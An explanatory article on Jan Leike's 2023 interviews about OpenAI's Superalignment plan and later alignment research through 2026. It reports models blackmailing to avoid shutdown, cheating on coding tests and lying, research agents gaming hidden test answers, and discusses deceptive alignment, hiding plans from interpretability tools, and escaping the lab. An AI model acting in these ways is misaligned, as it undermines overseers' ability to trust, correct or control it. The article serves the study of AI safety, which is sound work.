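# Jan Leike's 2023 Interviews on OpenAI's Superalignment Project

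## The two interviews and the four-year goal

In AI research, alignment means getting an AI system to act as the people responsible for it intend. On 5 July 2023 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced Superalignment, a project to align superintelligence, AI systems vastly more capable than any human. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI gave the project four years, a new team and a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far. Superintelligence did not exist, but OpenAI thought it could arrive within the decade and could lead to human extinction. The company admitted that it had no way to control such a system.

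Jan Leike co-led the team and wrote the announcement with Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI and its chief scientist. Leike's background was in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from a reward. He did a PhD on its theory under Marcus Hutter at the Australian National University, spent a short time at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and then worked at the AI lab DeepMind. He joined OpenAI in early 2021 and became its head of alignment.

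Leike explained the plan in two long podcast interviews within five weeks of the announcement. The first, Daniel Filan's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), came out on AXRP (the AI X-risk Research Podcast) on 27 July. Filan questioned the plan as a specialist. He pointed out that an AI that can do alignment research must already be clever, creative and good at thinking about misalignment, and asked what problems would remain for it to solve if OpenAI could align it. Leike replied that a superintelligence would be far more general, and that people would want much stronger proof of its alignment than a set of experiments can give.

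The second interview appeared on 7 August on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers with social impact. Rob Wiblin, its head of research, knew of the AXRP conversation and chose questions for people outside AI safety, or outside machine learning altogether. He also read out questions from listeners, one of whom asked why OpenAI did not first perfect GPT-4, its best model at the time, until no "jailbreak" (a prompt that tricks a model into breaking its rules) worked on it. Leike wanted that work to continue but doubted that it would help much with superintelligence, since his team was working on problems that did not exist yet.

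### Why human feedback would not be enough

The standard alignment method in 2023 was reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It starts with a model that has already learned to predict text from a very large collection of writing. The model produces two or more answers to the same prompt, and a human rater picks the best one. Developers use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers. Training adjusts the scores so that a wider gap between two answers means raters are more likely to prefer the higher-scoring one. Finally, the original model writes new answers, the reward model scores them in place of the raters, and reinforcement learning trains the original model to produce answers that score well.

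All of this depends on raters who can tell a good answer from a bad one. Leike told Wiblin that they mostly could in 2023, because the tasks people gave ChatGPT were not very complex. But human raters don't improve as AI systems do, and they will miss flaws once a model writes whole codebases or research papers.

Raters' mistakes also become training data. If raters approve code with certain kinds of bugs, the model learns which kinds they catch. It might learn to avoid all bugs or only those that humans find, since the ratings are consistent with both. Leike thought RLHF already did some damage of this sort. Raters reward false statements that they believe, which teaches the model to make things up. They also fail to reward true statements that they cannot confirm, in biology for instance, which teaches it to withhold knowledge. He found it "kind of crazy that RLHF works as well as it does".

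Leike told Filan about another weakness of RLHF. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with it, kept telling the same few jokes. RLHF tends to settle on whatever most raters like best, so its results depend heavily on who the raters are.

### The plan and its timetable

Leike planned to have AI work out how to align a superintelligence, rather than have his team do it by hand. The team would take a model about as capable as the best human alignment researchers, make sure it could be trusted, and have it do the research. Leike left building such a model to others because he was sure it would happen anyway. His team would focus on making the model trustworthy, in three steps. First, it would train the model with methods that still work when people cannot judge the output unaided, partly by using other AI systems to help them. It would then check the result by searching for bad behaviour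 and for signs of trouble inside the model. Finally, it would train some models to be misaligned on purpose, to see whether the checks caught them. If all went well, OpenAI could run the automated researcher on a huge scale, and each generation would help align the next until they reached superintelligence.

One of Wiblin's listeners suspected that Leike chose four years because that was when he expected human-level AI to arrive. Leike said that nobody knew how fast the technology would move. He had chosen four years as a compromise, soon enough to be useful if progress was quick and far enough off that the team had a real chance of succeeding.

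On AXRP, Leike worked backward from the mid-2027 deadline. The automated researcher should be mostly done by mid-2026, leaving a year to use it for aligning superintelligence. By mid-2025, the team should know which techniques could align the automated researcher and trust them enough to hand it a lot of work. The remaining work should then be overwhelmingly engineering. That left about two years for the basic research questions, and experts disagreed even about where to start on them.

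All these dates depended on having capable enough models, which did not exist in 2023. The team had fine-tuned GPT-4 on alignment data and tried using it to help with their own research, but it was "just not very useful". Leike told Filan that if better models came late, the project would take longer "for the best reasons", because superintelligence would be further away too. If they came early, the plan would have to change. The deadline therefore depended more on AI progress than on the calendar, and it was much less firm than the announcement suggested.

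Both interviewers asked what would happen if the models arrived on time but the alignment methods did not. Leike told Filan that OpenAI would have to tell the public it had missed its goal, and then see whether it could win more time or needed a different approach. He went further with Wiblin, saying that researchers should publish everything they had tried, with the results, and make the case that "we should all chill out". The leading labs would then have to get together, put more resources into alignment and slow down work on capabilities. He did not say how bad the evidence would have to be. He looked to governments, or to an international agency like the one for atomic energy, to make decisions that affect the whole world.

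Leike feared an ambiguous result more than a clear failure. He argued that nobody will deploy a system that everyone agrees is misaligned. In the case he feared, the system is probably fine, but a few experts are still uneasy and each week of delay might mean a billion dollars in lost revenue. The experts ask for another week, their tests are inconclusive, and they ask for one more. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats a "fairly ambiguous situation" of this kind as the default outcome of plans that use weaker AIs to align stronger ones. That outcome would fall short of OpenAI's own goal, because OpenAI defined solving the problem, in a footnote to the announcement, to include convincing the machine learning and safety communities that it had been solved.

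### How confident Leike was

Filan mentioned a play-money prediction market that put the project's chance of success at 15%. Leike's own estimate was 85%, up from about 60% a year earlier.

The market's 15% was for success within four years, while Leike's 85% was for "some version of the plan" ever succeeding in aligning superintelligence, even after delays and changes of method. Someone could accept both figures by believing that the plan, if it ever succeeds, has about an 18% chance of doing so by mid-2027 (85% × 18% ≈ 15%). But the people betting may also have thought less of the plan than Leike did, and the market price alone doesn't show how much of their doubt was about the method and how much was about the date. Leike gave no figure of his own for the four years.

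Leike's 85% is also separate from the question of whether AI will turn out well. When Wiblin put the probability of a very bad outcome between 10% and 90%, Leike said he would probably give the same range, though he thought his answer depended more on his mood than on the world. Even with alignment solved, people could misuse AI, or companies could use well-aligned systems to pursue goals that are bad for everyone else.

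Leike gave Filan five reasons for his optimism:

- The evidence of the past few years, from language models and from RLHF, had been better than he expected.
- Researchers could now measure progress on many parts of the problem, and so improve their methods step by step.
- The first target was only a roughly human-level system.
- Judging research is easier than producing it.
- Language models suit research work, most of which consists of reading and writing text.

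The first of these did the most to change his mind. While at DeepMind, Leike had helped develop RLHF with Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, and had thought they would probably fail to get it working well in the time they had. The method trains one neural network on scores from another, and similar setups were notoriously unstable at the time. Yet on many Atari video games, a system that learned from human judgments did almost as well as one that learned from the game's actual score. InstructGPT surprised him more. On the tasks OpenAI's customers were paying for, people preferred a small InstructGPT model to the plain version of GPT-3, which was about a hundred times larger. For GPT-3, the extra training took less than 2% of the computing power used to train the original model.

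Leike knew that RLHF would not align a superintelligence, but he took its success as evidence that alignment was easier than he had thought. If this first serious attempt had failed, he would have concluded that the problem was harder. The reasoning is sound, but it offers only limited support, because RLHF succeeded on tasks where people could judge the answers, and Leike's whole case for a new project was that this would stop being true. He also conceded to Wiblin that it is not very surprising that a model trained on human preferences does well when humans say what they prefer.

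The other good news was language models themselves. They are trained on an enormous amount of human writing about right and wrong, and users can simply tell a model what they want. A few years earlier, advanced AI had seemed likely to come from agents that learn by playing large collections of games. Such an agent might become very capable without ever learning what people care about.

Filan was not sure that this addresses the main problem. Nobody has a precise account of how a superintelligence should behave, so a model cannot have read one. Leike thought a capable model would not need one, because it could predict how Filan would react to almost any situation, including ones Filan had never written about. Developers have since relied on this kind of understanding. In 2026 Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* described how Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, guides its Claude models with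 written principles, which work only because the models already understand concepts such as "helpful" and "harmless".

But knowing what people want is different from caring about it. Wiblin raised this as the sceptic's reply, since a model could understand our wishes perfectly and play along until the day it stopped. Leike agreed that this was central to the worries about alignment. He had given Filan much the same picture, of a "really, really competent sociopath" who knows exactly what people want and decides not to do it. The spread of language models had made the understanding part of the task much easier, but Leike said that understanding was a first step and that getting models to care was the problem his team had set out to solve.

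### Leike's view in 2026

Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 and now leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic. In a January 2026 blog post, *Alignment is not solved*, he wrote, "This is the most optimistic I've been about alignment", though this time he gave no percentage.

Leike had been more nervous earlier in 2025, enough to write a memo about it inside Anthropic. In 2023 he had taken comfort from the fact that language models learn mainly by predicting the next word, which gives them little reason to develop long-term goals. Since then developers had added far more reinforcement learning, and the first models trained with a lot of it behaved badly. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on coding tests, OpenAI's o3 "lies a lot", and in experiments most such models were willing to blackmail people to avoid being shut down.

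He has said the memo "didn't age well". Anthropic tests its models with automated audits, in which one AI tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third judges what happened. On this measure, the Claude models of September 2025 were much better aligned than those of May, and the November model was better still. OpenAI's and Google's models also improved over the same period. Fairly simple changes to the training data almost eliminated some of the worst behaviour, such as the blackmail.

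These results have the same limit as the success of RLHF. Leike called this alignment "on easy mode", because people can still read and understand what the models do. Aligning systems that people cannot follow was still unsolved, and his team had not made much progress on hard-to-judge tasks despite spending much of 2025 on them. He remained optimistic because he still did not think humans had to solve that problem themselves. They needed a trustworthy automated researcher, which he now thought was "in sight".

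Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, draws less comfort from the same models. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which he posted as evhub (2025), he agreed that most current models were "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about future ones. Yashar Ali (2026) reported that in September 2026 Hubinger put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within the next decade at more than 10% and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve the problem.

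## Supervising work that people cannot check

Leike's plan requires people to judge alignment research that they could not have produced themselves, which seems hard when nobody knows how to align a superintelligence. Leike argued that judging work is usually easier than doing it. On the 80,000 Hours podcast he pointed out that picking a good smartphone is much easier than building one, and that employers can tell whether someone is doing a good job without doing the job themselves. Computer science has a formal version of this idea. For many puzzles, checking a proposed solution is quick, but finding one seems to be very slow. Leike told Filan that the same holds for alignment research, and that the field would already move faster if people only had to evaluate the work.

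Leike didn't think judging research was easy, and mentioned scientists who got away with fake results for decades. Examples such as the phone favour his argument, though, because people soon find out whether a phone works. He noted that in chess or Go it can be hard to judge a single move until the game is over. Much alignment research is closer to that case, since a method for controlling superintelligence might look sound for years before there is a superintelligence to test it on.

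*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), an OpenAI paper that Leike co-wrote, lists exceptions to the idea that evaluation is easier than generation. Judging a plan for solving climate change, for example, may require answers to complex economic questions, and those answers may depend on predictions about climate change.

### Giving the raters an assistant

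Scalable oversight refers to methods that use AI to help people evaluate work too hard for them to judge alone. The starting point is plain RLHF, in which a model writes some code and a person decides without help whether it is good. The next step is to add a critique model, a second language model that reads the code and points out possible bugs. The person then only has to check the reported bugs, which is much easier than finding them. Since people can judge critiques, developers can use RLHF to train the critique model as well.

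Recursive reward modelling repeats this step. A person and an assistant supervise a new system on a task that the person could not judge alone. The new system can then help people evaluate a harder task. Any fault in an early assistant could therefore spread to every system that people later train with its help.

Filan worried that people might accidentally train the assistant to write "pseudo-critiques", which sound good but do not identify real problems. With its help, they would get better at spotting things that only seem wrong, and would train the next assistant to do the same. Leike agreed that this was a key question for scalable oversight and did not argue that it wouldn't happen. He said researchers could measure how often it did. For example, they could deliberately train a deceptively aligned model, one that behaves well when observed but pursues something else, and see how much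 work it takes to get the model past the overseers.

Such measurements are difficult when nobody knows the right answers. One option is to give non-experts an AI assistant and have experts check their conclusions. Leike's team tried this on a small scale with people who could not code, but the participants "didn't even know how to ask the right questions". In alignment research, experts are also few and expensive, and they disagree with each other.

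Leike preferred to test people with deliberately planted flaws. Researchers damage a piece of work in a way that is hard to spot, show people either the original or the damaged version at random, and ask whether something is wrong. Because the researchers know which version they damaged, they can compare how well people spot flaws with and without an assistant, even on tasks that nobody could grade from scratch.

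### What the critique experiments found

Saunders and colleagues tested whether AI-written critiques help people find flaws in summaries. Raters received a long passage, a question about one aspect of it and a summary that answered the question, and had to list as many flaws as they could. Some worked alone, while others saw up to eight critiques by an AI model, which they could use, edit or ignore. The raters with help found about 50% more flaws. In summaries written by the model, unaided raters found at least one flaw in 54% of cases and aided raters in 78%.

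These figures could mean only that the model had persuaded people to accept bad critiques. To check, the researchers had people write deliberately misleading summaries and record the flaw in each one. Raters with the model's help found the planted flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for those without it. The summary writers judged about the same share of each group's criticisms to be valid (71% with help and 73% without). This is good evidence against Filan's worry, at least for this task. But the task was fairly easy, taking people about ten minutes at most, and even with help the raters missed more than half of the planted flaws.

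An assistant can also fail by leaving things out. To measure this, Leike proposed the discriminator-critique gap, which compares two versions of the same model. Researchers train one version, the discriminator, to tell flawed work from sound work, and ask the other to write down the flaws it finds. If the discriminator detects 80 of 100 planted bugs but the critiques mention only 60, the gap is 20 percentage points, and the model can detect at least 20 bugs that it does not report.

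Leike said a large gap would be very worrying. A small gap would be somewhat reassuring, because if one copy of a model hid malicious code in a program, another copy would presumably report it. This assumes that training a discriminator brings out whatever the model can detect. Leike thought it should, given enough data, because the training can draw on information anywhere in the network. Filan replied that the discriminator might only learn what seems like a problem to people. Leike answered that people can check why a damaged version is worse, though he conceded that this is not "ground truth".

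Saunders and colleagues had used a slightly different measure to look for this gap between the flaws a model can detect and those its critiques describe. They found a gap on summaries, and it was about as large in big models as in small ones. Results on simpler tasks were mixed, and critiques did better than the discriminator on addition problems. So critiques from larger models did not reliably describe a larger share of the flaws those models could detect. Part of the gap may be harmless, since a discriminator might recognise a careless writer's style without identifying any particular mistake.

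The Superalignment team then moved on to code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a GPT-4 model called CriticGPT to review programs written by ChatGPT. They paid contractors to add subtle bugs to the programs and explain each one. The contractors were also supposed to check that an existing AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code. Because they knew where the bug was, it was harder for a pseudo-critique to win by sounding clever. The team used these rankings to train CriticGPT with RLHF.

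CriticGPT caught more of the planted bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers typically had five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each program. For ChatGPT's own mistakes, raters preferred the AI critiques to human ones 63% of the time. CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had called "flawless", which supports Leike's claim that raters' mistakes were already getting into the training.

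But CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist, and its longer critiques contained more of these false reports. People who worked with it caught about as many bugs as it did alone, with fewer false alarms. They mostly removed bad comments rather than adding new ones, which works as long as people can recognise a bad comment. A contractor could invent and explain every planted bug, so the experiment did not show what would happen with flaws that people struggle to understand even after someone points them out. Leike wanted AI systems to plant the flaws eventually, because those flaws would be more like the ones an AI would really introduce.

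### From avoiding generalization to studying it

Even with good assistants, people will not be able to review everything an AI does. When no one is reviewing its work, its behavior depends on how it generalizes, or applies what it learned in training to new cases. For instance, people cannot tell from ratings whether a coding model avoids all bugs or only the ones they would catch.

Leike had originally planned to avoid this problem by having people check a random sample of all the work. The unchecked work would then be of the same kind as the checked work, and the model would never have to generalize to anything very different. He wanted to avoid that because neural networks often do badly on unfamiliar cases, and nobody understood why. By 2023 he was asking, "What if we actually did understand it?" Sutskever had been raising the question too, and OpenAI had recently started a team, led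 by the researcher Collin Burns, to work on it.

OpenAI trained InstructGPT almost entirely in English, but it also followed instructions in German, though it sometimes replied in English. ChatGPT had learned to refuse requests for help with crimes, but it might comply if the user framed the request as role play. Leike did not know why following instructions carried over to German while refusing did not always carry over to role play. If researchers could control how training carries over to new cases, they could train a model on questions they could answer confidently and rely on it for questions they could not answer.

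Leike told 80,000 Hours in August that the team would probably have "a pretty exciting paper" on the subject in two or three months, and the paper came out in December.

### Weak supervisors and strong students

Nobody could yet test how well people supervise a superintelligence. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) used a small model in place of the people and a large one in place of the superintelligence. They trained the small model, the supervisor, on correct answers, then had it label new questions, on which it made many mistakes. They then trained the large model, the student, on these labels. They also trained another copy of the large model on correct answers to measure how well it could do with perfect supervision, which they called its ceiling.

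Their main measure was the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) ÷ (ceiling accuracy − supervisor's accuracy)

If the supervisor gets 60% of questions right, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%, the PGR is (75 − 60) ÷ (90 − 60), or 50%. The PGR is 0% if the student only matches its supervisor and 100% if it matches the ceiling model.

Students did better than their supervisors in almost every setting, which the researchers call weak-to-strong generalization. This isn't an obvious result, because the training rewards the student for copying the supervisor's labels, including the mistakes. Burns and colleagues think it happens because the large model already has most of the relevant knowledge and needs the labels only to learn what the task is. The size of the effect depended heavily on the task.

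| Task | PGR with ordinary training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often above 50% for the largest students | A "confidence loss", which raised PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% for the widest gap between models |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, but sometimes above 40% when the models were close in size | Training a series of models, each on labels from the one before |
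| Predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer | About 10%, and almost never above 20% | Extra training on the conversations without the ratings, which added about 10 to 20 points |

The weakest results were on predicting people's preferences, which is what a reward model does in RLHF and is therefore the task closest to alignment. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF would probably work poorly on superhuman models without new techniques. The chess method is also important for Leike's plan, because he wanted each generation of AI to help align the next. Small steps worked better than one big step in chess, but helped only slightly on the language questions and not at all on preferences.

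The confidence loss lets the student disagree with its supervisor. In ordinary training, the target for each question is the supervisor's label. The new method mixes that label with the student's own current answer, rounded to a definite yes (1) or no (0):

target = (1 − α) × supervisor's label + α × student's answer

The number α sets how much the student's own answer counts. It starts at zero, so the student first learns from the supervisor alone, and rises to 0.75 for the largest models. Suppose α is 0.75 and the supervisor is 80% sure the answer is yes, but the student leans towards no. The target probability of yes is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.2, so training pushes the student towards no, whereas the supervisor's label alone would have pushed it towards yes. This helps when the student is much better than the supervisor, but it sometimes made the results worse when the two models were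 close in size.

Burns and colleagues gave two main reasons why their results might be too optimistic about human supervisors. One is that future models will probably be very good at predicting what people will say, because they learn from human writing, so they might simply give the answers their supervisors would give. The students in the experiment had no special training in imitating small models, and the largest students copied their supervisors' mistakes the least. To see what would happen if copying were easy, the researchers added the supervisor's answer to every question. The average PGR fell from about 20% to almost zero with ordinary training, and from about 80% to about 5% with the confidence loss.

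The other reason is that the students' training text probably included examples of people doing similar tasks. A superintelligence may have abilities that no human has shown, and these could be harder to bring out. A test with images was more encouraging on this point, because students that had learned from unlabeled pictures still recovered about 40% to 60% of the gap.

Burns and colleagues also assumed that the large model does not start out deceptively aligned. Weak labels may be enough to bring out the knowledge of a model that is not deceptive, but the experiments did not test a deceptive one. Weak-to-strong supervision was still an open problem in 2026, when researchers set AI agents to work on it.

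### Which lessons carry over

At Anthropic, Leike has worked on the related question of whether good behaviour that a model learns in one situation carries over to a very different one. Experiments on this question involve behaviour that people can still judge, so they do not test supervision of a superintelligence.

In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, including Leike, studied the kind of misbehaviour seen when some Claude models blackmailed people in experiments. Their tests put a model in a fictional situation where it could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in one of these ways 22% of the time.

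The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in situations that closely resembled the tests, but this only reduced the rate of misbehaviour to 15%. Examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasoning reduced it to about 3%, and more data of this kind reduced it to about 1%. Training on near-copies of the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Such training can therefore make things worse in one respect, because much of the problem remains but the tests no longer detect it.

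Another dataset worked better. In these conversations, the user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI only gave advice, without having to act on its own or resist temptation. Training on them still improved the model's test results just as much, with about one twenty-eighth of the data, and the model also did better in a broader audit. The quality of the advice was crucial. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles more closely, and when the researchers left out that step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

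Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on texts about Anthropic's principles and on fiction about well-behaved AIs. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. In a related experiment, the benefits of training on documents about the principles lasted through later reinforcement learning.

These results show that alignment training can generalize well beyond its own examples. In 2023, Leike wanted to understand generalization well enough to predict it, and these results do not yet make that possible. Kutasov and colleagues found the better methods by trying many datasets, mostly on Anthropic's small and medium-sized models, and they do not fully understand why some worked. The choice of method also mattered in released models. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on near-copies of the tests, and the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero.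 But Kutasov and colleagues found that in situations very different from that training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, the first model trained with the better methods.

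## Building and trusting an automated alignment researcher

Leike wanted better oversight and predictable generalization mainly for the automated alignment researcher. He expected AI to take over one type of task after another, while people concentrated on the tasks that were left. He did not expect it to replace his team one researcher at a time, because AI abilities are uneven. GPT-4, for example, knew more facts than any person but struggled with arithmetic.

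### Handing over the work

Leike told Filan that AI would need to do 99% or even 99.9% of the tasks before research really sped up. Suppose a project takes 100 hours of human work. If AI does half of it, people can finish twice as many projects in the same time. If AI does 99 hours' worth, people have one hour left per project and can finish 100 times as many:

output multiplier = 1 ÷ share of the work left to people

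The multiplier is 10 when AI does 90% of the work, 100 at 99% and 1,000 at 99.9%, so most of the gain comes from automating the last few tasks.

This assumes that human time is the only limit and that the AI's share of the work takes none of it. But people have to check what the AI does. If they spend three minutes checking each hour of AI work, a project takes them about six hours instead of one, and output rises about 17-fold instead of 100-fold. To get the full benefit, they would need to trust the system enough to leave most of its work unchecked.

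Some of these tasks are ordinary machine learning work, such as coding an experiment, running it and looking at the results. Leike expected other people to automate that anyway. Wiblin thought many readers had taken the announcement as a plan to train a very good machine learning researcher, but Leike said this would not help alignment in particular. His team wanted to automate decisions about what alignment research to do, such as which experiments might improve scalable oversight or what to try after finishing a paper. He thought faster progress on these questions would make a large difference because experts disagreed so much about them.

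He planned to split even this work into small tasks and chain them together. A system that only has to read a paper and suggest the next experiment does not need long-term goals. Filan doubted this, because choosing a good next experiment seems to require thinking about the whole project. Leike replied that people could describe the wider goal in the prompt and rate each suggestion straight away, so training would not have to reward the system for how a project turned out years later. He accepted that this might make the system less capable, since it only had to be useful to his team and did not have to compete with other products.

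### Aligning only the next model

Leike told 80,000 Hours that he did not know how to align a superintelligence, and that perhaps nobody alive today could work it out. He wanted to solve the easier problem of aligning the next model, which he called "GPT-N+1". If human researchers can do that, an AI system as capable as they are should be able to do it too. Once people have aligned such a system, it can help align a slightly more capable successor, which can then help align the next one. Leike called this bootstrapping. He thought the eventual method for aligning superintelligence would look very different from anything in use in 2023, and might come with mathematical guarantees.

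The argument works only if people can confirm at every step that the new model is aligned enough to help with the next one. Wiblin pointed out that misjudging the first model could misdirect all the later work. Small risks also add up. If each of ten steps had an independent 95% chance of going well, the chance of all ten going well would be only about 60%.

One of Wiblin's listeners asked how OpenAI could know, before it was too late to correct a mistake, that an AI's solution would work all the way to superintelligence. Leike thought the question assumed that people would press a button and do whatever the system told them. He expected researchers to study the results at each step and publish them for others to criticise, while automated tools monitored the system. But his team of about 20 people, which he did not expect to grow beyond 100, might have to supervise the equivalent of millions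 of AI workers. He said that working out how to do so was the problem they were trying to solve.

### Checking whether the training worked

Leike worried more about measuring how aligned models were than about making them more aligned. Since a deceptively aligned model looks fine while people are watching, he distinguished training methods, which make a model more aligned, from validation methods, which test whether the training worked. Developers must not train on the validation tests, or the model may learn to pass them without being aligned. Anthropic later ran into this problem when it trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on near-copies of its blackmail tests.

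Leike suggested training one model with scalable oversight and another by generalizing from easy questions to hard ones. The two models could then check each other's answers, and researchers could look into any important differences.

Leike's main candidate for a validation method was interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Researchers can measure every artificial neuron exactly and change any value, which Leike compared to having a perfect brain scanner. The measurements are hard to understand, however, because one neuron can respond to many concepts and one concept can involve many neurons.

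OpenAI had tried to automate this work. Its researchers ran text through GPT-2, an older model, and recorded how strongly each neuron responded. GPT-4 then wrote an explanation of what the neuron did. To score the explanation, GPT-4 used it to predict the neuron's responses to new text. The team did this for all of GPT-2's roughly 300,000 neurons and found, for example, one that responded to text about Canada. Most of the explanations were poor, and Leike thought single neurons were probably the wrong thing to explain. He still liked the approach because it covered the entire model in detail, which no team would have attempted by hand.

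Leike said that if interpretability tools found signs that a model was plotting against people, developers should not just train the model until the signs disappeared. Doing so would probably make the tools useless, because the model could learn to hide its plans from them. Finding no such signs would also be weak evidence of safety unless the tools could reliably detect deception. Leike thought that interpretability might prove unnecessary, and that even a complete understanding of a model might not show anyone how to align it.

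Testing these checks on deliberately deceptive models risked creating what the team was trying to prevent. The team would therefore give each model a harmless secret goal, such as running a Python command that has no effect whenever the model predicts that nobody is watching. Leike compared this to hiring someone to break into an office and having them shake your hand once they are inside. He would not train a model to copy itself out of the lab, because it might succeed.

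If a model needs a lot of help to lie consistently enough to pass every check, models are less likely to become such good liars by accident. The comparison is imperfect, because a model that became deceptive on its own might hide its deception differently. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that several properties that help people monitor frontier models were weakening.

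### Objections to the plan

Filan worried that any system able to do alignment research would already be dangerous. Leike replied that nobody knew which skills would come first. He wanted to measure how well models could lie or copy themselves out of the lab, and compare that with how useful they were for research. Wiblin suggested that escaping might prove easier than alignment research. Leike was fairly optimistic that models would do a lot of useful work before they could escape. He said that ordinary security could make escape harder for a while, but that developers would eventually have to show that a model did not want to escape.

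Leike thought many problems would remain after people had aligned such a system. A superintelligence would be far more general, and it could also think much faster than people and work with many copies of itself.

Another objection is that the same system could speed up work on making AI more capable. Leike pointed out that large models take months to train, and alignment researchers could use the existing system in the meantime. He also argued that if both fields benefited equally, alignment would gain more because it was smaller. That depends on what "equally" means. Suppose there are 100 alignment researchers and 1,000 people working on capabilities. Adding 10,000 AI researchers to each field would make the two almost the same size, but making everyone 100 times as productive would leave alignment research a tenth as large. For the fields to become similar in size, companies would have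 to use about as much computing power for automated alignment research as for automated capabilities research.

When Wiblin asked for the best argument against the plan, Leike said automated research might come too late, after people had to solve many of the problems themselves. He said he would still do much the same work in that case. Better alignment methods would work on more capable models, so a system would have to be more advanced before it could become catastrophically misaligned.

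The hardest objection to answer is that people might be unable to tell good research from bad. Leike relied on his view that judging research is easier than doing it. Bowkis and colleagues (2026), at the UK AI Security Institute, challenge this in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. They argue that much alignment research consists of "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", where human approval does not show that an answer is correct. AI researchers could therefore make more unnoticed systematic errors than human researchers do. Even if every result were correct, someone could combine them badly and wrongly conclude that a system was safe.

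Like Leike, Bowkis and colleagues look to scalable oversight and better generalization for a solution, but they expect these errors to be hard to prevent and see major research problems unsolved. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), he writes that people have "a real shot" at automating this work safely, although failure is also plausible. He suggests starting with experimental research, which is easier to check, and using it to help automate the more conceptual kind.

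### Nine agents and an old problem

In April 2026 Anthropic published a test of this easier kind of research, co-authored by Leike. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked AI agents to find better ways to train a strong model on a weak model's labels. The experiment used two small open models and the task of predicting which chat answers people prefer. Burns and colleagues had recovered only about 10% of the performance gap on this kind of task.

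Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods. Their best PGR, the share of the gap recovered, was 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, coming up with their own ideas, running experiments and sharing findings on a forum. The agents' best method reached 0.97, and the whole effort cost about $18,000. One of their simpler methods, which reached 0.68, trained the strong model first on the labels the weak model was most confident about and then on all of them.

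Leike had planned to give his automated researcher small, separate tasks, but these agents did better with more freedom. In early trials, a fixed sequence of steps made them run full experiments before they had done a quick test of the underlying idea. They did benefit from different starting points, without which they soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress.

The agents also cheated in ways none of the researchers had predicted. On maths problems, one found that the most common answer was usually right and ignored the weak model. On coding problems, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Some recovered hidden test answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. The researchers disqualified the entries they caught.

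Even honest agents could submit unlimited attempts and see the score each time, so their search was partly fitted to the test. This is the mixing of training and validation that Leike had warned about, and it makes the results on other tasks more informative than the 0.97. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method reached 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, where it still did twice as well as the human-tuned methods. The second method tested reached 0.75 on maths but made coding results worse.

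Wen and colleagues also tried one leading method on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, using Anthropic's own training system. The score rose by half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. They suspected the method didn't work because they hadn't drawn out the model's own preferences well enough, but they had tried only one simple way of doing so.

### Ten failures and a stronger model

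A second Anthropic experiment, described by Chen, Wen and Kirchner in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* in August 2026, dealt directly with misbehaviour. The researchers chose ten problems with existing tests, including deception, jailbreaks and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They trained small open models and were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model. A separate AI monitor read their code before each attempt, and the researchers hid one test for each problem from the agents.

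The best methods closed part of the gap to a perfect score, ranging from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). On all ten hidden tests, the agents' top-scoring method improved on the original model. The gains also held on models up to 4.7 times larger. However, the trained models became worse at following precise instructions in all ten cases. In five cases, the drop was about 10 to 12 percentage points, which the experiment's check for lost abilities was not sensitive enough to reject. A monitor found cheating in 2.4% of attempts, less than one might expect from the April experiment. Most of these attempts reran the same method in the hope of a luckier score.

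For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety research each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the human ideas on all seven, after about six hours of work on average. However, the human researchers could not test and improve their ideas, while the agents tried roughly 150 methods per problem and kept the best, which also gave them more chances to get a lucky score. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat this as a direct comparison. They also started 30 new runs from the human ideas, and these did no better than runs where the agents chose their own direction.

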